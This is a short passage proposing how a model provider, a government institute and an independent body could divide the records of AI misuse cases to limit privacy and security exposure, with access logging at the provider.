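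Three organisations could divide the records of each case. The provider could keep the conversation and the user's identity for a fixed period and release them only under a court order or in an emergency. A government institute that already handles dangerous test material could store the model's answer and an expert's assessment of it, without the user's name. An independent body could receive the coded case records, remove duplicates and publish the totals. A thief who broke into the institute would then get the answer without the name, and one who broke into the independent body would get only coded records and statistics. The provider would remain the weakest point because it holds both the user's identity and the original answer, so it should limit which employees can open these files and log each access.
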